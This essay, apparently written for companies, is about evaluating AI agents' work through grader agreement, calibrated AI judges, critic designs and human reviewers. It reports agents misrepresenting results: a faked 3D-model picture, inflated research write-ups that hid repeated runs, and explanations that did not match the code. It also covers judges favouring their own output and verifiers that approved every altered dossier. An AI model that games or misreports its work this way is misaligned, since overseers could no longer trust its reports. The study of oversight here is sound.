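As agents improve, their failures become harder to see. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier attempts, and only a closer look showed that the prongs holding the stone were crude. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture that was supposed to show its 3D model, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the model itself was malformed. An evaluator who looked only at the picture could easily have accepted the work.

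### When experts disagree

The simplest measure of how consistently experts grade is percentage agreement, the share of outputs on which two graders reach the same verdict. It can be misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other, since two graders who reject nearly everything will agree nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance if each grader kept their own totals of acceptances and rejections but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

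Suppose two experts grade two batches of 100 memos. About half the memos in the first batch are good, but very few in the second are.

| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 47 | 1 |
| Only the first expert accepts | 3 | 3 |
| Only the second expert accepts | 3 | 3 |
| Both reject | 47 | 93 |
| Percentage agreement | 94% | 94% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 92.3% |
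| Cohen's kappa | 0.88 | 0.22 |

In the second batch, each expert accepts 4% of the memos. By chance, they would both accept 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.16%, and both reject 0.96 × 0.96, or 92.16%, so they would agree on 92.3% in total. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923), or 0.22. The experts agree that most of the memos are bad, but they agree on only one of the seven that at least one of them would accept, which is a problem if the purpose of grading is to find the good ones.

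Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether a deliverable was acceptable. At the time, no agent passed more than 2.5% of the projects, and two graders who each accepted a random 3% of deliverables would agree 94.2% of the time. The reported rate is therefore weak evidence of how well evaluators would agree about good work. The same rate would be much stronger evidence now that an agent passes 41.3% of the projects, but Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as deliverables became more complex.

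Evaluators also compared pairs of AI deliverables and either chose the better one or called a tie. They agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, or about 0.36 on the same formula. They chose opposite winners only 5.9% of the time, so in most disagreements one evaluator called a tie and the other picked a winner.

High agreement doesn't prove that the experts are right. Three evaluators who judged the bathroom from the picture alone might all have accepted it.

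When experts disagree, their reasons are often more useful than kappa. Suppose two buyers disagree about whether the cleaning memo compares the price with "current" quotes, because one would accept a quote from last year. The department can fix this by limiting how old a quote can be. But if they disagree about whether a 5% saving justifies the trouble of changing suppliers, the head of purchasing has to decide how much trouble she is willing to accept, because a more detailed rubric won't help.

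### What grading by hand costs

Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index took 11.4 minutes on average to decide whether a deliverable was acceptable, with a suggested maximum of 20. Three evaluators therefore spend about 34 minutes on each project, which is about 5% of the time a professional needs for the median project. Evaluating all 240 projects takes them about 137 hours.

Grading will probably take longer as agents get better, because an evaluator can reject an eight-second video almost immediately but has to examine everything before accepting a good one. Twenty minutes seems short for grading the largest projects, some of which took professionals more than 100 hours.

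A rubric takes time to write as well as to apply. An expert could probably read a single two-page memo and give an opinion in less time than it would take to write seven good criteria. A rubric makes more sense if the company wants a similar memo for each of its 150 most expensive contracts, since the expert can reuse most of the rubric and several people can share the grading.

Grading by hand becomes impractical at a larger scale. APEX has almost 15 criteria per task, and Bencheck and colleagues collected eight responses to each of the 400 tasks from each of ten models. Grading them all takes about 474,000 verdicts. At 30 seconds each, people would need nearly 4,000 hours, so the team used an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, as the grader.

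## AI models as judges and reviewers

An AI judge gives finished outputs a score or a verdict, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did for APEX. An AI reviewer, a separate model from the one that did the work, looks for defects and reports them for repair. For the cleaning-contract memo with the wrong notice date, a judge might return "17 out of 20", while a reviewer might return "The memo puts the last date for notice at 31 October, but the contract requires notice by 30 September", which the agent can use to correct the memo.

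Before relying on an AI judge, the company needs to know how often its verdicts match experts' verdicts. For a reviewer, it matters more whether the agent's repairs improve the work. A reviewer that raises some false alarms can still be useful if the agent checks each finding before changing anything.

### Calibrating a judge

The company calibrates a judge by having it grade outputs that experts have already graded. For example, the judge might grade 200 of the department's old memos, of which experts found 100 good and 100 defective.

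| | Good memos | Defective memos |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 95 | 40 |
| Judge rejects | 5 | 60 |

The judge's sensitivity is the share of good outputs it passes, here 0.95. Its specificity is the share of defective outputs it rejects (its detection rate), here 0.60. Some studies count a defect as the "positive" result, which swaps sensitivity and specificity.

The judge now grades 1,000 new memos and passes 800. Those 800 include most of the good memos and 40% of the defective ones. If θ is the true share of good memos, then

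observed pass rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The estimated share of good memos is (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1), or about 73%. Out of 1,000 memos, the judge would then pass 691 of the 727 good ones and 109 of the 273 defective ones, for a total of 800, which matches its 80% pass rate. The correction estimates how many accepted memos are defective but doesn't identify them, so anyone who uses all 800 will be using about 109 defective memos.

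*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge's raw score overstates low pass rates and understates high ones. For this judge, the crossover is at a true pass rate of 89%. The raw score would be 67.5% if half the memos were good and 95% if all of them were. When the true pass rate rises by 10 points, the raw score rises by only 5.5, so a real improvement could easily look like noise.

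The corrected figure is less certain than the 1,000 verdicts alone would suggest, because it also depends on 200 expert grades. Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% interval of about 64% to 82%. Treating the judge as perfect would give a much narrower interval, 77.5% to 82.5%, which doesn't contain the corrected figure. Even if the judge graded a million more memos, the uncertainty would still be about 8 points either way, and only more expert grades could reduce it.

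Lee and colleagues estimate that a company would need about 200 expert grades to get an interval less than 10 points wide for a judge that has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 and passes 30% of outputs. They suggest starting with around ten good and ten defective outputs, then using the results to decide which kind to collect more of. For example, when most outputs are defective, errors in the estimated specificity usually matter more, so the experts should grade more defective ones.

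The experts shouldn't see the judge's verdicts before giving their own. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of whether items that AI models recommend exist in a product catalogue, the labelling form showed the judge's verdict. The study acknowledges that this pulls human labels toward the judge's, which would make the judge look more accurate than it is.

### When the correction fails

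The formula's denominator measures how well the judge separates good outputs from bad ones. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the judge passes good and bad outputs equally often, so its verdicts carry no information about which outputs are good, and the formula divides by zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable, and its interval much wider, as the denominator approaches zero.

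Correcting for the judge's errors can also fail when there are too few labelled examples of one kind. For one film catalogue, *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three labelled items from outside the catalogue to estimate specificity from, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. The study kept its raw rates as the main result, which seems right, but those rates still include the judge's errors.

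Even a judge with high specificity can be misleading when what it looks for is rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments by different reviewers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the model correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar ones and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. With those error rates, it would report that 3.2% of pairs were similar even if none were. If it reported 6%, the true rate would be about 3.3%.

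That study applied its correction to 65,704 pairs, including pairs written by two humans, although the labelled sample contained no such pairs. It assumes that the error rates carry over, which it calls plausible but untested. The same problem arises whenever a company switches to a new agent. The correction still works if the share of good memos changes, because the formula accounts for that, but the judge's specificity falls if the new agent's mistakes are harder to see.

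Suppose a new agent makes subtler mistakes, so the share of faulty memos that the judge rejects falls from 60% to 40%, while the true pass rate stays at 73%. The judge now passes 85% of the memos, and adjusting this with the old calibration gives 83%. The company will wrongly think that the new agent is 10 points better. Experts should therefore grade a fresh sample after any major change to the agent or the judge.

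### What judges get wrong

Judges also make systematic errors. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) lists earlier research on biases related to an answer's position, its length, and whether the judge wrote it. Position bias is the easiest to deal with. The company can run each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time, and count a win only if the same memo wins both times.

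Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output above work that is as good or better. A model may choose its own output because it is the best, so measuring the bias requires independent evidence of quality. In a hiring experiment quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), models preferred résumés they had written, even after controls for résumé quality. The measured bias against human-written résumés ranged from 68% to 88% across major models.

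A stronger judge may still favor its own output. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models in which greater capability did not reduce this self-preference and could make it worse.

Even mild self-preference can distort a comparison. Suppose 70% of the agent's memos and 70% of the staff's are good, and the judge uses the same model as the agent. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 for both groups, but a specificity of 0.60 for the staff's memos and 0.45 for the agent's. It will pass 83% of the agent's memos and 78.5% of the staff's, so the agent will appear better. Calibrating the judge separately on each author's work removes the gap. Using a different company's model as the judge may reduce it, but that model needs calibrating too.

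A judge can also notice a defect but have no way to report it. Zhang, Wang and Lei studied their company's food and drink ordering agent, using generated conversations with a Singapore coffee brand's version. An AI judge scored each conversation on whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalised its replies. In one batch, the automatic checks caught 2 of 9 recurring problems that human reviewers had confirmed. In another batch of 100 conversations, they flagged nothing, while people confirmed 23 distinct defects.

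The judge detected more problems than these figures suggest. It noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes described a problem with the cart or with order confirmation, such as an order placed without clear approval. The rubric had no category for such problems, and the judge filed 113 of them under brand voice. The check that could block a release did not use the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

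In one scenario, a customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. The agent should check the cart for dairy before confirming. The judge also classified this problem as a brand voice issue.

Some of the 125 notes may have been false alarms, since the bugs they described were only suspected. Still, the company could probably have caught much more by adding categories for cart contents and safety and connecting them to the release check. It would also need to show the judge the whole conversation. The judge caught errors visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic or the wrong language, more easily than errors that could only be found by comparing several turns.

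### Seventeen ways to check an agent's work

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether checking leads to better work. The study compared 17 ways of building checks into a harness, the software that runs an agent and gives it tools. It used seven coding models and about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench, an agent types commands to do jobs such as configuring a web server, and in SWE-bench Verified it fixes bugs. Each model was to attempt each task three times under each design.

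The designs form four layers, based on when the checking happens and who does it. Initial instructions tell the agent to test its work, and reminders repeat this while it works. A completion gate stops the agent when it tries to finish and tells it to inspect its changes, run checks or continue working. In independent review, a separate model, the critic, examines the result and sends its findings to the agent.

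| Layer | Designs | Gain on Terminal-Bench (points) | Gain on SWE-bench Verified (points) | Cost relative to no added checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions | 2 | 1.2 to 3.3 | −1.1 to 3.9 | 0.93 to 1.08 |
| Reminders | 3 | 3.5 to 5.4 | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.85 to 1.12 |
| Completion gates | 8 | 0.7 to 6.0 | −0.5 to 6.2 | Up to 1.76 |
| Independent review | 4 | 5.9 to 9.5 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.00 to 1.25 |

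Without any added checks, the models solved 55.1% of attempts on Terminal-Bench and 70.9% on SWE-bench Verified. They seldom tested their work along the way. On Terminal-Bench, agents followed only 6% to 14% of their file-editing steps with a recognisable check before the next edit, depending on the model.

The critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus, a fairly cheap model. It started with no memory of the agent's work, read the task, and could run its own tests on the agent's files but not change the files. In one task, the agent wrote a search pattern for a log file. The pattern passed the agent's own tests, but the critic tried a line in which the date came before the network address, and the pattern missed it. In another, the agent rewrote an old COBOL program in Python, and the critic found that the new version wrote a minus sign where COBOL's unsigned field left it out. In both cases the agent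 fixed the fault and passed, while the same model without a critic failed.

Rechecking its own work sometimes helped an agent find the same fault. After one completion gate, the model MiniMax-M2.5 found and fixed the date problem. But extra testing can also damage the work. One agent set up a code repository, then deleted it to prepare for another test and lost part of the configuration. Another left test content on the branches it was supposed to serve. Both failed tasks they had passed without the added checks.

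Independent review has a clearer advantage over self-checking on Terminal-Bench than on SWE-bench Verified, where the best review design gained 6.6 points and the best completion gate 6.2. Much of the gain from review on SWE-bench Verified came from one model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, which improved by 14 to 21 points. Among the other six models, the best completion gate gained an average of 6.7 points and the best review design 4.8. For those models, the main advantage of review on bug fixes is its lower cost. Completion gates that rejected the agent's work cost about 1.5 times as much as no added checking, while review cost at most 1.04 times as much.

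Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also had raters compare visual work, such as games and 3D scenes, without knowing which version had extra checks. Review again did well, winning more comparisons than it lost by 13 to 24 percentage points, depending on the design. The completion gate they tested had a margin of only 2.7 points, and the instructions and reminders they tested did slightly worse than no added checks.

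### Why no review design won on both benchmarks

All four review designs gave the critic the task and the agent's changes, and two also gave it a log of everything the agent had done. Some critics based their checks on the task's requirements alone, while others also used the agent's assumptions and claims.

| What the critic saw | What guided its checks | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
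| Changes | Requirements and claims | +5.9 | +5.1 |
| Changes | Requirements | +6.9 | +6.6 |
| Changes and log | Requirements and claims | +8.4 | +6.1 |
| Changes and log | Requirements | +9.5 | +3.9 |

The best design on Terminal-Bench was the worst of the four on SWE-bench Verified. This may be because the log is more useful evidence for some jobs than others. Whether a web server works can depend on commands that leave no trace in the changed files, whereas the changed code contains nearly everything that matters about a bug fix. But this can't be the whole explanation, since the log slightly improved the results on bug fixes when the critic also used the agent's claims.

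The critic's effect also varied by model. On Terminal-Bench, a critic given neither the log nor the claims raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 19 points and lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code's by about 1. When the critic was given the log, Qwen3.7-Max's gain fell to 15.5 points and Kimi-K2.7-Code gained 7.1.

Chance probably contributed too. Each design had about 630 attempts on each benchmark. If these were independent, the difference between two designs would have a standard error of about 2.5 points, roughly the size of the gaps between the two designs that each scored highest on one benchmark. The study is therefore good evidence for using a critic, but weak evidence about which kind to use. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues recommend showing the critic the task and the changes by default, partly because including the log made it 29% to 43% more expensive.

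More review raised the average success rate on Terminal-Bench, with diminishing returns. One critic brought it to 62.7% at $0.47 per attempt, including the agent's own work. Four critics working separately brought it to 65.8% at $0.62. Four successive rounds of review and repair brought it to 66.1% but cost $0.77, because the agent had to resume work each time. A second round raised Qwen3.7-Max's success rate from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code's from 60.7% to 58.3%, so a company should test extra rounds on its own agent before paying for them.

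These percentages come from the benchmarks' automatic tests, so they leave out improvements and damage that the tests can't detect. The gains could also be smaller in everyday work, because the researchers deliberately included tasks that the models sometimes failed. A correct finding helps only if the agent has time to use it. In one run, the critic confirmed a real fault, but the agent reached its 45-minute limit before finishing the repair.

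### Two AI verifiers that accepted every altered dossier

A reviewer that can run tests has an advantage over one that only reads a file of evidence. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) tests a reviewer that only reads the file. Its system, EvidenceNet, decides whether agents have correctly reconfigured a computer network. EvidenceNet collects readings from the routers into a file, checks them with fixed rules, and has an AI verifier judge whether the evidence supports the intended result.

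The researchers took six sound dossiers and made four altered versions of each, every one with a single defect that a reader could see: an outdated reading, output from an undeclared command, a later reading that contradicted an earlier one, or a monitoring summary presented as raw router output. The altered dossiers passed EvidenceNet's existing rules, which didn't cover these defects.

Two AI verifiers, based on GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, assessed each dossier three times in random order. Both accepted all six sound dossiers and all 24 altered ones. A simple rule-based program accepted only the six sound ones.

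The comparison favours the program, because the researchers wrote its rules for these four defects, and it would probably miss any other kind. The 24 dossiers are also variations on only six network tasks, and stronger models might have done better. Even so, the verifiers had no detectable ability to tell good evidence from bad. Their sensitivity on this test was 1 and their specificity 0, so the correction formula has a denominator of zero and their approval carries no information.

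Repeating the assessment didn't help, because each verifier gave the same answer about each dossier all three times. Each verifier gave 72 wrong verdicts, and a company that took consistency as a sign of reliability would have trusted them.

A company should use a program for any rule it can state exactly. In the contracts job, a program can compare each file's hash with that of the current version and reject a quotation from an outdated file. It can also list contracts whose amendments don't appear in the agent's log. An AI reviewer is more useful for questions that don't reduce to exact rules, such as whether a later clause changes the meaning of the quoted one.

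### What an agent's claim of completion is worth

The same study shows that the success of every command can prove little about the resulting network. Zhang, Huang and Qiu replayed 45 sequences of router commands, 32 of which produced the intended network. An assessment method using only the record of commands and their immediate results could not confirm any of the 32 successes and rejected all 45 sequences. When EvidenceNet also examined the network afterward, it classified every case correctly.

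An agent's written account can be incomplete or even misleading. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a better way of training AI models. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time. Epoch AI compared the results with a technique recently published by human researchers that neither model had seen. After adjustment for its slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, and it apparently copied earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

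Both models reported inflated results after repeating nearly identical training runs, which gives random variation more chances to produce a good score. If a useless method's score has a standard deviation of one point from run to run, the best of ten runs will look about 1.5 points better than average. While working, Fable 5 wrote that its repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up mentioned them only briefly and only for some of the measures. Sol's write-up didn't mention its repeats. Both write-ups also described their methods in detail without making clear that those methods did little or already existed.

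Owen and Bye are unsure how far this was intentional cheating, but an evaluator doesn't need to know. The evaluator can count the runs in the log, ask for every score, and repeat the chosen method with fresh random settings. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all such research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of delegating it.

A newer model can mislead in a similar way. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a tentative two-day test in which an automatic grader marked some of the model's runs as cheating. On a first reading, the model's explanations of its solutions made the grader seem wrong. Only a closer look at the code revealed that its numbers differed slightly from those in the explanations, which materially changed what the code did.

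An agent's claim of success is weaker evidence the more often the agent also claims success for defective work. Suppose 70% of an agent's outputs are good, and it claims success for 98% of those and 90% of the defective ones. After a claim of success, the chance that the output is good rises only to 72%. If the agent reports that it failed, the chance drops to 32%. An evaluator should therefore take an admission of failure seriously and treat a claim of success mainly as a list of things to check.

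### Reviewers with the same blind spots

Adding a second reviewer seems an obvious way to catch more defects. If each reviewer misses 20% of them and their misses are independent, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. Reviewers that tend to miss the same defects do less well. With a miss rate *m* and a correlation ρ between their misses, the share that both miss is

*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*).

If two reviewers each miss 20% of defects and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%, of defects. Out of 100 defects, the first reviewer misses 20. An independent second reviewer would catch 16 of those, but the correlated one catches only 8 for the same fee.

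Adding reviewers may not close the gap. Two reviewers would both miss the same 12% of defects if 11.1% were invisible to every reviewer and each reviewer independently missed 10% of the rest. A third reviewer would then reduce the share that everyone misses to 11.2%, and adding more could never reduce it below 11.1%. If the reviewers were fully independent, a third would reduce that share to 0.8%.

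Two copies of one model are likely to make many of the same mistakes. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* gives an intuitive reason. To judge an answer, a model more or less has to answer the question itself and compare the results. If the author and the judge are the same model, they will tend to reach the same wrong answer, and the judge will mark it correct. The same applies when copies of one model review the same work or debate each other.

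Different models can also miss the same defects. The two verifiers in the dossier test accepted the same 24 defective dossiers, although both verifiers came from the same developer and might be more alike than most. The correlation between their errors can't be calculated because neither caught any defects, but using both was no better than using one.

A company can measure how much two reviewers' misses overlap by planting known errors in its own work. If it plants 50 and each reviewer misses 10, independent reviewers should have about two misses in common. Six in common would imply a correlation of 0.5. The estimate is rough with so few errors, but it would show whether the second reviewer catches much that the first misses.

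Changing the model won't help reviewers catch an error if they lack the information needed to detect it. Suppose the company gives two AI reviewers the contracts spreadsheet and the quoted clauses, but not the amendments. Neither can discover that an amendment changed a notice period, even if they come from different developers. Giving one of them access to the whole contracts folder would probably catch more errors than adding a third reviewer to read the same spreadsheet.

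## What human reviewers catch and miss

A person who checks the contracts spreadsheet may notice mistakes that every AI reviewer misses. But people also have weaknesses as reviewers, and researchers described several of them decades before anyone delegated work to an AI agent.

### Automation bias and lost vigilance

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and to discount information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem that the system didn't flag. A lawyer makes an error of commission by accepting the agent's answer that a renewing contract "ends", and an error of omission by skipping an ambiguous clause because the agent didn't mark it "unclear".

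The classic account of why people make poor monitors is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about industrial plants. A company automates a process because a machine runs it better than a person, then asks a person to check that the machine is running it properly. Experiments had already shown that even highly motivated people can watch effectively for rare events for only about half an hour. People also monitor a system less well once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because they can write down numbers without noticing what the numbers are. Operators who no longer run the process also lose the skills they would need to take over. Bainbridge therefore suggests that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training.

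Suppose 1% of the rows in the contracts spreadsheet are wrong and a reviewer spends a minute on each row. The reviewer will come across an error about once every 100 minutes, and each correct row in between is another reason to trust the agent. Reading clauses is more active than watching a dial, so the half-hour limit may not apply exactly. But people who use AI regularly describe the same decline. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," said one of 12 users interviewed by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) for *Looks Fine to Me*.

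### When the code is wrong but the checks pass

Dissanayake and colleagues then ran an experiment with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each used a coding agent to write six short functions, such as one that adds up members' charges. The researchers controlled the agent's first version of the code, so each participant received two correct functions, two with a silent defect and two that visibly failed. Participants had to get each function through automatic checks before moving on. The instructions said these checks covered only basic functionality.

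| Agent's code | Automatic checks | Tasks with a recorded result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Pass | 72 | No defect to find |
| Silent defect | Pass | 71 | Participants fixed 28 (39%) |
| Visible failure | Fail, with a comment revealing the problem | 71 | Participants "readily identified" the faults; no rate given |

The missing rate for visible failures matters little, since the comment pointed out the problem and participants weren't supposed to submit a function that failed the checks. The silent defects are more informative because participants had to find them on their own.

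In nearly all of those 71 tasks, participants did more than the required checks, but the extra work often could not have exposed the defect.

| How far the participant got with a silent defect | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Ran only generic checks, such as repeating the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
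| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect after a targeted check | 26 |
| Fixed it some other way | 2 |

The agent's billing function ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Nine of 12 participants fixed this defect. Another function was supposed to merge overlapping classes in the same room, but it also merged classes that ran back to back. To expose this, a reviewer had to test a class that ended exactly when the next one began. Only one of 12 participants fixed it.

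Participants' confidence barely reflected these differences. On a scale of 1 to 5, it averaged 4.5 for the billing function and 4.1 for the class function. The defect survived in 43 tasks, and participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of them. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, in which 20 professionals used an agent to analyse data. Those who had said beforehand that they trusted AI more were more confident in the result, but graders did not rate their work higher.

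Time spent was a better sign than confidence of whether participants had fixed the silent defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 on the others, although some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. On the tasks where they fixed it, they also spent more of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A company that judges reviewers by how much they click and type could easily reward the wrong people.

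After participants saw the results for their first three functions, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the last three. They were no more likely to run extra checks, but their checks were better targeted and they interpreted the results better. The improvement may have come from the feedback or just from practice. One participant suspected a "trap" after seeing the first results, and most people don't approach ordinary work with that suspicion.

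A visible failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct function came in between. This is weak evidence because only six people saw the second sequence, but it is what Bainbridge's account would predict.

The 39% is an average over six planted defects in short programs, so it isn't a general detection rate for human reviewers. Participants with more Python experience did better, and some would probably have tried harder if the code had mattered to them. The table of failures is probably more widely useful, because a reviewer of any kind of work can run a check that misses the defect.

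### Reviewing a record of the agent's actions

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied people reviewing a web-browsing agent. Magentic-UI, the Microsoft interface they used, shows a trace of what the agent did, with a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. Each of their three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants could watch the agent, correct it and try again, but they still got the wrong result in 1 of 9 completed attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to price the aquarium passes. One participant read in the trace that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, but the cart contained two. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent guessed the youth price. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer. Another participant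 saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the second study tried three shorter summaries of finished work: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

| Summary | Right verdicts on wrong answers | Right verdicts on correct answers | Average time |
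|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each summary came with different questions, so some may have scored better because their questions were easier. The participants' reasons are more informative than the scores. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show a sensible plan without showing which step the agent carried out badly.

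For the third study, the researchers added the requirements and assumptions to the full trace and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. Each participant judged four answers with the standard display and four with the new interface. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the study's reported percentages and averages.

| | Standard display | New interface |
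|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found errors about 15% faster with the new interface, but they didn't find more of them. The two extra right verdicts were on correct answers that participants had rejected with the standard display. People also became more confident when they were wrong. With so few participants, the 95% interval for the gain in speed includes zero, and the interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes it.

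The green ticks beside the requirements may explain some of that confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent had wrongly recorded as met still got a tick.

Participants also disagreed about what counted as an error. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes, but judged that five was enough. Three noticed that aquarium prices varied by day, but one wanted the average price, another the highest price and the third the weekend price. In the second study, the researchers realised partway through that "insufficient information" was a reasonable verdict on several answers they had meant to be either right or wrong. Accepting a known flaw changes the specification, so the company should date and record that decision like any other change.

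### Helping reviewers catch more

Most advice on helping reviewers comes from experiments in which people made single decisions with an AI recommendation in front of them. Jarmak (2026) warns that nearly all the evidence on human oversight in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a review of research and engineering practice, predates agents that work through long tasks.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five older experiments with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when they made checking the AI's answer easier than solving the problem unaided. Jarmak advises giving reviewers something that could prove the output wrong, such as a test they can run, instead of an argument that it is right. The closest test on agent work was of the new interface for Magentic-UI, which made checking faster but did not raise the number of errors caught. Easier checks may help more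 when the evidence doesn't come from the agent. For the contracts, a program could open the signed contract beside all its amendments, including any that the agent never read.

Asking reviewers to commit to an answer before they see the AI's is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", design features that interrupt automatic acceptance. Jarmak describes a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which such features reduced overreliance among 199 participants but did not eliminate it. Participants liked the most effective versions least, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. But *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing functions failed to reduce bias in judgments about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

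None of these experiments involved an agent's finished work. The method would still be easy to try on the contracts, by hiding the agent's label until the lawyer has read and classified the clause. It is harder to apply to a 50-page report because the reviewer can't write their own version first, but they could note roughly what they expect the main figures to be.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested forcing functions on a task closer to agent work. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some of which contained deliberate errors. Before giving their verdict, participants answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, questions about what would happen if a step changed, both, or neither. People who considered assumptions accepted fewer flawed drafts than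 people who considered "what if" questions. But neither group differed significantly from the people who answered no questions, and in an analysis that adjusted for differences between tasks and participants, the assumption questions were associated with less accurate feedback. Participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, so their ratings are a poor way to choose between such designs.

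A reviewer can answer "Have you reviewed this?" by ticking a box, but other questions require them to name the evidence that would expose a defect. For a change to a program's access rules, Jarmak suggests asking which boundary changed and which refused request shows that the boundary still holds. Similarly, a lawyer checking a contract marked "ends" might have to say what would show that it renews instead, and where they looked for it.

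No study described here tested this kind of question on agent work, but the results from *Looks Fine to Me* make it seem promising. Participants fixed the silent defect in 26 of the 35 tasks in which they produced evidence that could reveal it, and in only 2 of the other 36. But people who already suspected the defect would have known what to test, so these results don't show that the question would help someone who didn't suspect it.

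*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that set out to double the number of code changes its engineers completed with AI, and nearly did so after ten months. Each reviewer then had about twice as many changes to review, and a larger share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without any comment. The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat, as did the rate of follow-up fixes. Automated reviewers may have caught what people missed, many of the changes may have needed little review, or there may have been defects that nobody had noticed yet.

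The study by He and colleagues didn't test a limit on reviewers' workload, so it doesn't show what the limit should be. Older evidence gives only a general reason to have one. Jarmak cites a study of pathologists in which time pressure made errors from automation bias more severe, though not more frequent. A company could find its own limit by giving reviewers batches of different sizes and measuring how many known errors they catch in each.

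### Planting errors to measure detection

To do that, the company can plant errors, as it might to compare two AI reviewers, and count how many each person catches. For the contracts, it could proceed as follows:

1. Choose rows that a lawyer has already confirmed are correct, and keep a copy of them.
2. Change one thing in each. For example, mark a renewing contract "ends", move a notice date by a month, or quote a clause that an amendment has replaced. Base most of the changes on mistakes the agent has really made.
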